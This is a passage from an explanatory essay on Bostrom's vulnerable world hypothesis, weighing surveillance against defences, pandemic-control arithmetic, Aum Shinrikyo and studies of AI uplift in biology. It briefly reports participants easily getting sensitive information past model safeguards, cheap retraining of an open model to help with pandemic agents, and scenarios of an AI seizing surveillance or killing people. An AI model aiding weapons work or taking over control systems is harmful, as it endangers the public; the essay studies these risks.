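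Bostrom's other answer is that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 vulnerabilities, where individuals or small groups could cause the devastation. How much risk is worth accepting depends partly on how long the tyranny would last. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes from *The Precipice*, Ord says that a dystopia is an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. He calls one that ends and leaves humanity's prospects open "a dark age in our story". Ord adds that the internet and encrypted messages also help rebels, so technology may not shift the balance towards rulers, but encrypted messages would be of little use under the full Panopticon.

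### What each side has to assume

The comparison of expected harms can now include tyranny explicitly. As before, let *p* be the probability that the world is vulnerable, *s* the share of the danger that the system would remove and *D* the harm of devastation. Let *T* be the harm of a lasting world tyranny, *t*₁ its probability with the system and *t*₀ its probability without it. Leaving aside money and lost privacy, the system is worth building only if

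*p* × *s* × *D* > (*t*₁ − *t*₀) × *T*.

The system can therefore be justified only if it raises the risk of tyranny by no more than *p* × *s* × *D*/*T*. The table gives this limit in percentage points for some illustrative values.

| Chance the world is vulnerable | Share of danger removed | Devastation as bad as tyranny | Devastation a tenth as bad | Devastation a hundredth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
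| 5% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 50% | 15 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 90% | 81 | 8.1 | 0.81 |

The relative harm matters as much as the probabilities. A civilization could recover from a disaster that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation, while a tyranny that lasted for thousands of years might be ten or a hundred times worse. Someone who believes this could think the world is very probably vulnerable and still reject the surveillance system. Bostrom's case is much stronger if the danger is extinction, or if the devastation would happen repeatedly.

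Suppose a world government would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, which is one reading of Caplan's figure, and that this tyranny could not arise otherwise. The system would then pass the test in only two of the nine cases, both of which assume devastation as bad as the tyranny. Now suppose instead that the risk of such a tyranny is 0.3 per cent, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and that the system would triple it. The increase would be about 0.6 percentage points, and the system would pass in six cases. These estimates cover different periods, and a serious calculation would have to convert them to the same one. Even so, people who agree completely about black balls could reach opposite conclusions about the system because they disagree about how likely it is to lead to tyranny.

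Tabarrok's doubts about motive reduce *s*. If a system could remove half the danger, but there is an even chance that its rulers won't use it for protection, it removes only a quarter on average. The Ye Wenjie effect also reduces *s*. Bostrom's point about the drift towards surveillance raises *t*₀, which makes the system look better, because a tyranny that would have come anyway does not count against it.

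The sum also treats *s* and *t*₁ as independent, which probably biases it in favor of the surveillance state. To remove more of the danger, the authorities would have to leave fewer places unwatched, let fewer countries stay outside the system and give fewer people the power to block a search, but dissidents would need those same gaps to organize against a tyrant.

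## The case for defences and safer invention instead of surveillance

A society that could withstand an attack would have less reason to watch everyone who might attempt one. Some writers therefore want to invest in defences and influence the order in which technologies are developed. They think defences cheap enough to close a vulnerability are possible more often than Bostrom thinks.

### Choosing what to develop first

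Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002, and the idea has since attracted people who reject universal surveillance. It involves changing the order in which technologies are invented, which may be possible even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. A vaccine that exists before an engineered virus could prevent a pandemic, while the same vaccine ten years later would come too late for many people. Where protection cannot come first, developing it sooner still gives attackers less time.

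Some technologies are clearly protective, such as the flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft that Nielsen (2024) cites in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Others are much harder to classify. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield would make an American first strike more tempting, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine could help an aggressor who immunized his own side and then released the disease. When Nielsen asked well-informed people about brain-computer interfaces, some thought them obviously protective and others obviously dangerous.

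Surveillance is among the technologies whose protective value is disputed. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed it as one of the technologies with wide potential to reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Both can endorse differential technological development and still disagree about the Panopticon. Nielsen advises regularly reassessing which technologies count as protective, using independent judgments from varied sources.

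Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom, in 2002, was too dismissive of imperfect bans. Door locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition to nuclear power seems to have prevented or delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop, without any direct ban. But Bostrom was worried about technologies such as self-replicating robots, where a single breach could be fatal.

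### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, added a political condition to the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants faster progress on technologies that protect people without making them depend on a central authority. He calls his version "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, chiefly defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

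Buterin argues that strong defences help free societies survive. Switzerland could leave much of its power to the cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a powerful protector. Similarly, he argues that faster vaccines reduce the pressure to pursue people who spread disease, and that secure computers reduce the need to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers. Switzerland is only one case, though, and Buterin gives some of the credit to its political strategy.

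His programme covers physical infrastructure, protection against disease, cybersecurity and what he calls info-defence. He distinguishes cybersecurity from info-defence by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone can agree that someone emptying a stranger's bank account is an attacker, but people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation.

Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), quotes Bostrom's "freedom tag" as an extreme example of seeking safety through central control. Buterin replies that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He points to Covid-19, where research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The WHO's delay is the stronger example, because the origin of the virus is still disputed.

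One of the 2025 essay's two main changes was to connect technologies that help people survive with those that help them thrive. For example, solar panels and batteries provide clean power in ordinary times and keep homes running when the grid fails. People may therefore buy such technologies for their everyday benefits and gain some protection, without believing that a catastrophe is near.

Buterin also came to accept stronger limits on dangerous technology. Critics in AI safety had objected that defences might take decades to build, while superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years. His first proposal in response was legal liability for harm, possibly extending to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to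 99 per cent for one or two years. In one design, industrial AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so they could not single out one owner.

This "soft pause" resembles Bostrom's plan to build surveillance in advance and leave it mostly unused. Both would require people to trust whoever controlled the switch. But a group that seized Buterin's switch could only shut down data centres, whereas one that seized the Panopticon could watch people at home.

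In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applies his programme directly to the vulnerable world hypothesis, in response to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He writes that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that universal surveillance would need a dominant power to run it, which a world of rival states lacks, and that a powerful AI could take over the system and use it to attack. Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and his case depends heavily on whether the defences would work. He gives the most detail on defences against disease.

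### Stopping an engineered epidemic

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. Protective measures lower it to an effective number, R. An outbreak grows while R is above one, and shrinks and dies out if R stays below one.

Buterin guesses that better air could reduce transmission 4-fold, immediate testing and quarantine another 3-fold, and stronger immune defences in the airways another 1.5-fold. Together these would divide R₀ by 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says it would be enough to stop even measles. R₀ for measles is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so an 18-fold reduction would bring R to one or less, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8. Buterin gives no measurements to support these factors, and they assume that nearly everyone is covered.

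Partial coverage gives a more realistic test. Suppose someone releases an airborne virus with an R₀ of 6, about twice that of the original strain of Covid-19, and society has three defences:

- **Clean indoor air.** Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps cut transmission 4-fold in the buildings that have them, and 80 per cent of transmission would otherwise happen in those buildings. The share that remains is 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4.
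- **Protective equipment.** A mask halves both the virus its wearer breathes out and the virus its wearer breathes in, and each person wears one in 60 per cent of encounters. Each side of an encounter then contributes a factor of 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.7 leaves 0.49.
- **Early detection.** Sixty per cent of infected people find out and isolate soon enough to prevent 70 per cent of the infections they would have caused. This prevents 42 per cent of transmission and leaves 0.58.

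With all three defences, R = 6 × 0.4 × 0.49 × 0.58, or about 0.68, and the outbreak dies out. Any two alone would leave R above 1, at 1.18 with clean air and masks, 1.39 with clean air and detection, and 1.71 with masks and detection. The 4-fold cut is Buterin's guess, and 60 per cent is the share of people who take precautions in a fictional pandemic he describes. The other figures are illustrative.

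| R₀ of the pathogen | Clean air only | Clean air and masks | All three | Buterin's 18-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 4.80 | 2.35 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 7.20 | 3.53 | 2.05 | 1.00 |

With partial coverage, the three defences together stop any virus with an R₀ below about 8.8. They would slow measles but not stop it in a population without immunity.

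Slowing an epidemic can still save many lives. If the virus with an R₀ of 6 starts with 100 cases and meets no defences, the sixth round of infections alone has about 4.7 million people. With clean air and masks but no early detection, that round has fewer than 300. If each round takes five days, six rounds take a month. Buterin hopes a future system could get a new vaccine or other protection to people around the world in that time. With all three defences, the original 100 cases would lead to about 310 infections in total.

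Multiplying the factors assumes that people's precautions are independent, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose the same 60 per cent of people always wear masks and isolate promptly, while the other 40 per cent do neither. The average level of precaution is unchanged, but if everyone mixes at random, R rises from 0.68 to 1.07 and the epidemic grows. Nearly all of that transmission is between people who take no precautions. This is a reason to favour clean air, which protects people whether or not they cooperate.

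### What these defences would miss

An R below one limits the spread of a disease after its release but does not prevent the initial infections. If an attacker infected a million people at once, an R of 0.68 would still lead to about 3.1 million infections in total. Anthrax barely spreads from person to person, so nearly all the harm comes from the first exposure. Clean air would also do little against a disease carried by insects, food or water.

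The standard PCR test looks for known genetic sequences, so detecting an unfamiliar virus would require broader sequencing of samples from the environment. Buterin believes that enough real-time sequencing would make it very hard for a disease to spread around the world unnoticed. This would still be monitoring, but for pathogens rather than suspicious people. In his fictional pandemic, cryptography and differential privacy protect the data from people's air testers.

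Buterin says his biological defences do not cover mirror life or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognize these organisms. He expects that people could find defences against both threats, but he doesn't describe them in detail.

An intelligent attacker could also look for what the defenders have overlooked. A participant in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any people can plan against. Buterin's essay contains a partial answer, which is that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. The apocalyptic residual would be much harder to deter.

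Defences also need funding. A filter in a restaurant protects the customers' families and colleagues as well as the customers, but the owner pays for it. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little of such shared protection, and suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others. Governments do not reliably make up the shortfall. The United States' budget proposal for 2026 included a cut of about $361 million to BARDA, the federal agency that funds the development of medical defences against pandemics and biological attacks.

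### How the state of the world changes the danger

If clean air can turn a pandemic into a small outbreak, the danger of a virus depends on more than its biology. Nielsen makes this point about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that ordinary people could follow to cause a catastrophe. He once thought that whether such recipes exist depended only on the laws of physics and the current level of technology, but came to believe that other facts about the world matter too.

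Nielsen's main example is immunity. A virus with an R₀ of 6 spreads rapidly if nobody is immune, but if 85 per cent of people are immune, each case infects only 0.9 others on average and the virus dies out. The order of inventions also affects how dangerous a technology is. In Nielsen's other example, long-range nuclear missiles would pose a different danger if someone had built an effective missile shield before many countries had the missiles.

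Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis is the optimistic counterpart to Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nielsen says he implicitly believed it for most of his life. It supports open and ambitious scientific research, with limits only on obviously harmful applications, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He now doubts that this policy can be right forever. But if danger depends partly on the state of the world, people can make the world friendlier by building defences.

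Societies can become more vulnerable without inventing anything. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination after the disease disappeared, so most people alive today have no immunity to it. A release of smallpox would probably do much more harm now than in 1970.

### Fragility without an attacker

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues in *The fragile world hypothesis* (2020) that civilization could also become vulnerable through its own complexity. As societies depend more on tightly connected systems, a failure in one can spread to others. The result could be a catastrophe that no single invention caused and nobody intended. Manheim treats this as a possible kind of vulnerable world in which the danger builds up gradually.

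The more systems a city depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If a city needs 50 systems and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working throughout the year, the chance that all of them work is about 95 per cent. If it needs 1,000 such systems, the chance falls to 37 per cent. Giving each system an equally reliable backup would raise that chance to 99.9 per cent if the backups failed independently, but they often would not, since one power cut can disable both a machine and its backup.

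Surveillance would do little about fragility, which involves no plot to discover. Resilience would help against both accidents and attacks. Buterin says most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from the initial blast and radiation, and he favours tools that let communities live without long supply lines. Buterin and Ćirković also see settlements beyond Earth as protection, though Ćirković concedes that they are not a near-term prospect.

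Manheim's argument is also a problem for d/acc, because sensors, filters and automated vaccine production would give a society more systems to maintain. A defence that fails safely, such as a window that opens, adds less fragility than one that needs a constant supply of imported chips.

### A map of possible technologies

Defenders could prepare better if they knew which dangerous inventions were coming. Ćirković thinks Bostrom relies too heavily on the urn metaphor, which makes invention look like a matter of luck. He proposes a "metatechnological map" of possible inventions and the ones each depends on, much like the technology trees in strategy games. Researchers could then identify black balls before anyone invented them and recommend against developing them.

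He compares this to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines cannot tell which of thousands of parts has failed, but a good mechanic can, even without knowing every part in detail, because he knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to break. Ćirković thinks researchers could build a similarly rough picture of technology through exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build. They could combine this with patent analysis, expert surveys and computer models, as some forecasters have done for the aerospace industry.

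Ćirković anticipates the objection that technology is too complex to map. He replies that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible. Orville Wright, for example, doubted that any aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. But Ćirković admits that such mistakes do not prove a useful map is feasible. The inventions that matter most are also the hardest to map, since a black ball may depend on science nobody has discovered yet.

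A further objection is that the map would be dangerous, because a list of research to avoid is also a guide for anyone seeking a weapon. Nielsen does not discuss Ćirković's proposal, but he compares the general problem to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name can summon it. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, once described in an interview how simple a crude bomb could be. He left out important details, but the physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Ćirković's own paper gives an earlier example. H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel, which helped inspire Leo Szilard's idea of the chain reaction.

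The mapmakers could publish only broad warnings and keep the details secret. They would then face Szilard's problem in the "easy nukes" story, because it is hard to defend a ban on research without explaining it. A coarse map might still help science funders avoid a risky field without knowing exactly which experiment in it would be catastrophic.

### Where destruction keeps the advantage

Bostrom supports protective technology but thinks it cannot be a complete answer. In the worst case, destruction would keep its advantage over defence even at technological maturity, so waiting for an adequate defence would be pointless.

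How much good defensive research can do depends on how long civilization must wait for a defence. Suppose that, until a weapon has an adequate defence, each year carries a 5 per cent chance that somebody uses it to devastate civilization. Civilization would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving a 20-year wait, a 77 per cent chance if faster research shortened the wait to five years, and a less than 1 per cent chance if the wait lasted a century. Differential technological development can therefore be extremely valuable if a defence is possible, but otherwise it can only delay the disaster.

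Nielsen accepts that such cases may exist. He calls them "dominant" recipes for ruin, meaning they are extremely hard to defend against in any environment. He thinks that if there were a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. He finds that example implausible, but takes self-replicating machines more seriously. Self-replicating organisms have transformed the planet before, when early microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

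Nobody knows what share of possible black balls would be dominant. If the share is small, defences could remove most of the danger and weaken the case for surveillance. On the earlier comparison of expected harms, halving the chance that the world is vulnerable also halves the added risk of tyranny that would be acceptable in exchange for surveillance. Bostrom could accept this and still argue that the remaining half of the danger has to be dealt with.

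### Does attack or defence tend to win?

Evidence about the balance between attack and defence is uneven, and it differs greatly between domains.

The best historical case for defence against disease is clean water. Nineteenth-century engineers largely defeated cholera in the cities they rebuilt, without identifying who carried it. Buterin hopes clean air will do the same for airborne disease. But a human attacker might redesign a virus to get around defences, a threat those engineers did not face with cholera. Nielsen cites experiments on mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. Researchers accidentally made the virus more lethal, and later work produced versions that killed even vaccinated mice. These experiments suggest that an attacker could overcome a particular vaccine, but not that the altered virus could pass through an air filter.

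Buterin believes defence will eventually win in cybersecurity, because developers will be able to use the same bug-finding tools as attackers and fix their programs before releasing them. He supports this with a chart of falling error rates in high-quality code, based on a survey by an AI research tool, and admits he is more optimistic than most experts. He also notes that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars held in cryptocurrency has gone unstolen for over a decade, even though a thief could remain anonymous. This is evidence that careful people can protect valuable targets, but weaker evidence that old, unmaintained software in hospitals or power stations can be protected.

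With nuclear weapons, attack has had the advantage over defence since 1945. No country can reliably protect its cities from a large missile attack, so survival has depended on deterrence, which works only against opponents who have something to lose.

**Pollution.** People have repaired several kinds of environmental damage. Air pollution in London has fallen greatly since the nineteenth century, and the ozone layer has been recovering for decades. Buterin stresses that these improvements took deliberate effort, including the international agreement on ozone. They are most relevant to Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which many small harms add up. The damage grew slowly enough for people to respond, and most polluters were not trying to cause it.

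To help protect people from deception, Buterin recommends prediction markets and Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows corrections when users from different political camps find them helpful. He doesn't measure how well either works, and he expects that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult.

Nielsen observes that violence between people has generally declined over the past four centuries, even as technology has given individuals more power. Shared norms and better institutions, rather than defensive technology, probably explain much of this decline. Buterin has argued that strong defences in one domain can make up for weak ones in another. That can be true in an ordinary war, where a navy may save a country with poor fortifications, but secure computers would not protect anyone from an engineered virus.

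## Could individuals or small groups come to destroy a civilization?

The need for surveillance or defences depends on how many people could one day cause mass destruction and how many of them would. A Type-1 vulnerability requires people who are both able and willing. If *N* people are able and a share *p* of all people are willing, the expected number who are both is *N* × *p*, provided ability and willingness are independent.

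| People with the ability | One in a million willing | One in 100 million willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 80 |

If only 10,000 specialists have the ability, probably none of them is willing to use it, even at the higher rate. If everyone has it, there would be 80 attackers even at the lower rate. That might not be enough to devastate civilization if each could destroy one city, but it would be far more than enough if any one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions.

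### How many people would do it

Bostrom bases his figure of more than one person in a million on reasoning rather than a count. He argues that people differ so much in character and circumstances that some fraction will choose almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating. He sees a partial parallel in computer crime, where some hackers have disabled city services for ransom and others do damage for political reasons or out of curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer.

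One critic of his argument replies that very few people want a global catastrophe, and that they want it for different reasons. Some would use mass killing to achieve something else, and governments could sometimes negotiate with them. Others want the world to end for its own sake. Nobody can bargain with them, but they are much rarer, and the critic expects such a small group to have fewer contacts and less skill.

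The objection that few people want to destroy civilization is stronger for some weapons than for others. Someone who releases a pathogen that could kill billions has to accept that civilization might end. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where individuals can make nuclear weapons, each attacker needs only to want one city destroyed. Bostrom applies his figure of one in a million to people who would do that. They are probably more numerous than people willing to destroy civilization, because they could include nationalists and extortionists who would be horrified by the end of the world.

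Airline pilots provide a rough check on how often people who have the means to kill hundreds of others do so. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately flew it into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators concluded that a captain of the Mozambican airline LAM had deliberately crashed his aircraft in 2013. If about a million people have flown airliners in recent decades, these two cases would be a rate of two in a million, in a profession that screens its members. Destroying a city is a far more extreme act than crashing an airliner, so the rate for that should be lower by some unknown factor.

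If the critic is right that such motives are rarer, and the true figure is one in 100 million, the residual would be 80 people instead of 8,000. On Bostrom's assumption about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, about half the risk would remain.

There is little research on who these people are. Ćirković warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people, since experience can expand or shrink it. He claims that repression radicalizes people. He also suggests, without offering data, that those who turned against the world because they opposed a tyranny may keep a moral sense that makes them easier to win back. Nielsen writes that individuals and groups have a long history of trying to bring about an apocalypse. Many of them were seriously mentally ill and not very competent. Some expected to die, while others expected to be among a chosen few who survived.

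### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo combined apocalyptic aims with money and scientific training. It began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would begin in 1997 and destroy most of humanity, but that Aum's members would be saved. After the movement ran unsuccessfully for parliament in 1990, its top leaders turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it, according to Nielsen.

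They tried several kinds of weapon. They bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium, but never came close to having a bomb. They also tried to spread disease in and around Tokyo, apparently without making anyone seriously ill, because what they released was harmless or nearly so.

Aum's chemical programme did much more damage. Members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. The historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, writes that police later found enough sarin to kill over four million people, though Aum could not necessarily have reached that many with it.

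Aum failed to kill on a larger scale mainly because making and spreading these weapons was harder than its leaders expected. A plant meant to produce sarin in bulk never worked as planned. In the underground attack, members released impure sarin by a crude method. They were in a hurry because the leaders had learned of a coming police raid and hoped to disrupt it. The Matsumoto attack was aimed at judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the movement. Aum's deadliest attacks were therefore meant to protect the organization, even though its leaders hoped for the end of the world.

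The Aum case is evidence that people with apocalyptic aims are not always isolated and incompetent. It also suggests that Bostrom's residual is hard to count, since most of Aum's members knew nothing about the weapons, and those who did expected to survive. In the 1990s, money, science graduates and several years of work were not enough to kill thousands of people, let alone devastate a civilization. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe, a scientist at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, says that lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. If he is right, anything that supplies expertise could remove this unplanned protection.

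### Can AI supply the missing skill?

The table above assumes that willing people are as likely as anyone else to have the ability. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people with the motive rarely also have the biological expertise and resources. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will change this, because it "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Some people have had both the motive and the ability, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001.

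*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI lets beginners do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

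The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

Some secondary results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent of participants succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (worse with AI) to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

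The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Because so few people succeeded in either group, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12 and 27 per cent.

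The study also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through, which made the work easier than it would be in reality. But the participants were beginners with only four hours of training in how to use AI, whereas a group like Aum could assign the work to science graduates. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

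A second experiment, done entirely on computers, had a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Those with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

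The two experiments are compatible if knowing the answer to a question is only a small part of laboratory work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models' mistakes were also an obstacle. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the research organization RAND also found frequent wrong advice when they analyzed the participants' conversations, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Better models could remove that obstacle fairly quickly, while a lack of manual skill would take longer to overcome.

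### How many steps have to succeed

Olvera makes a broader argument for doubt in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. Making and using a biological weapon takes many steps, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If an attack took seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the overall chance would be less than 1 per cent. If AI made one step certain, that chance would only double.

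This calculation depends on the attacker having only one try at each step. Someone who could attempt each step three times would have an 87.5 per cent chance at each and about a 39 per cent chance overall (0.875⁷). Even if attackers had only one try, 100 groups with a 0.8 per cent chance each would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attackers often can't keep trying, because materials run out and failures attract attention. Olvera allows that a group with very large resources might do better, so her argument is much more reassuring about a lone beginner than about a rich and patient organization.

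### What developers report about newer models

AI companies replace their models faster than researchers can complete laboratory trials of them. In a reflection on the biology trial, METR (2026), which tests AI systems, observes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release schedules. Newer models were available by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. The main public evidence about those models is in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks.

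Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the models as having reached CB-1 but judges that they have not reached CB-2. It calls this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons limited, though uncertain.

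These are a company's judgments about its own products. "Treating" a model as having a capability is partly a precaution, so it does not establish that a beginner could use the model to make a weapon. In an outside review of Anthropic's later finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 stays below CB-2, MCNAIR points out that the assessment depends heavily on evaluations run by people, which are slow to repeat for every new model.

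Anthropic warns most clearly about well-resourced groups rather than isolated individuals. If so, the early danger would come from organizations like Aum, and there are few of those. That isn't yet a Type-1 vulnerability like "easy nukes", but it could be one if a single successful attack could kill billions. Bostrom thinks civilization in such a world would probably be destroyed within a few years under the default condition. He cites Aum and Al-Qaeda as groups that sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them.

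### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image molecules, is a possible black ball that scientists identified before anyone could make it. Some researchers were working on its basic elements out of curiosity. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread unchecked. They thought such bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and urged that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Nielsen notes that many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life joined the warning and publicly gave up the work.

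At meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, researchers discussed how to apply the warning. Mirror-image molecules aren't dangerous in the way a living mirror-image organism would be, and a ban on all mirror-image chemistry would rule out drugs that could be useful. But each further component that chemists learn to make could bring them closer to building a whole organism.

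The episode is evidence against the image of people drawing balls from an urn without seeing them, because these researchers recognized a danger early, told the public and stopped. But restraint was unusually easy, since nobody was close to success, few laboratories were involved and a living mirror bacterium had little obvious commercial value. Without the warning, well-meaning scientists might have created the organism without understanding the risk, which would have made it a Type-0 vulnerability. It would become a Type-1 vulnerability only if the work later became cheap and easy enough for small groups.

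### Why faster discovery matters

Nielsen thinks that people who find a rogue AI implausible tend to overlook the danger from one that obeys its users. He argues that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm, and that people often cannot have one without the other. For example, quantum mechanics made possible much of modern medicine, materials science and computing, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons.

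An AI far more capable than human scientists would speed up both kinds of discovery. It might quickly find a cheap route to mass destruction that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. It would also reduce the expertise and money needed to use what it found, so *N* in the table would grow even if *p* stayed the same.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects such refusals to be unstable because armies, some open-source groups and people who believe that no truth should be off limits will want models without them. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

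Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions, helped by AI, will deal with problems as they arise. He accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working in the short term, but he worries about speed. If a serious new danger appeared every 20 years and governments needed 10 years to respond to each, they could keep up. If discovery became ten times faster, a new danger would appear every two years, and governments would fall further behind with each one unless they also became much faster.

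Nielsen assumes that such an AI will exist and does not try to show when it will arrive. He also assumes that it can act in the physical world, which matters because the laboratory trial suggests that good advice alone is not enough to complete the work. Faster discovery affects when a black ball appears more than whether it does. Bostrom claims only that dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", so his hypothesis could be true without advanced AI.

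### What survival so far can show

Nobody has destroyed civilization yet, which is some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the world since 1945 has faced a 1 per cent annual risk of destruction or almost none. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 80 years is about 45 per cent. After 80 safe years, the probability that the world faced the 1 per cent risk falls from 50 to about 31 per cent.

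Only survivors can do this calculation. If the disaster would have killed everyone, anybody who looks back will find a record of survival, however dangerous the past was. Some people conclude that the record is therefore no evidence of how dangerous the past was. The philosopher John Leslie argued the other way with a well-known example, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not wonder why if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning applies to extinction.

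The disagreement matters less for the vulnerable world hypothesis, because Bostrom counts a disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity as civilizational devastation. Such a disaster would leave billions of people alive to observe it, so the fact that none has happened since 1945 is evidence that the risk of one was not very high, at least with the technologies people had.

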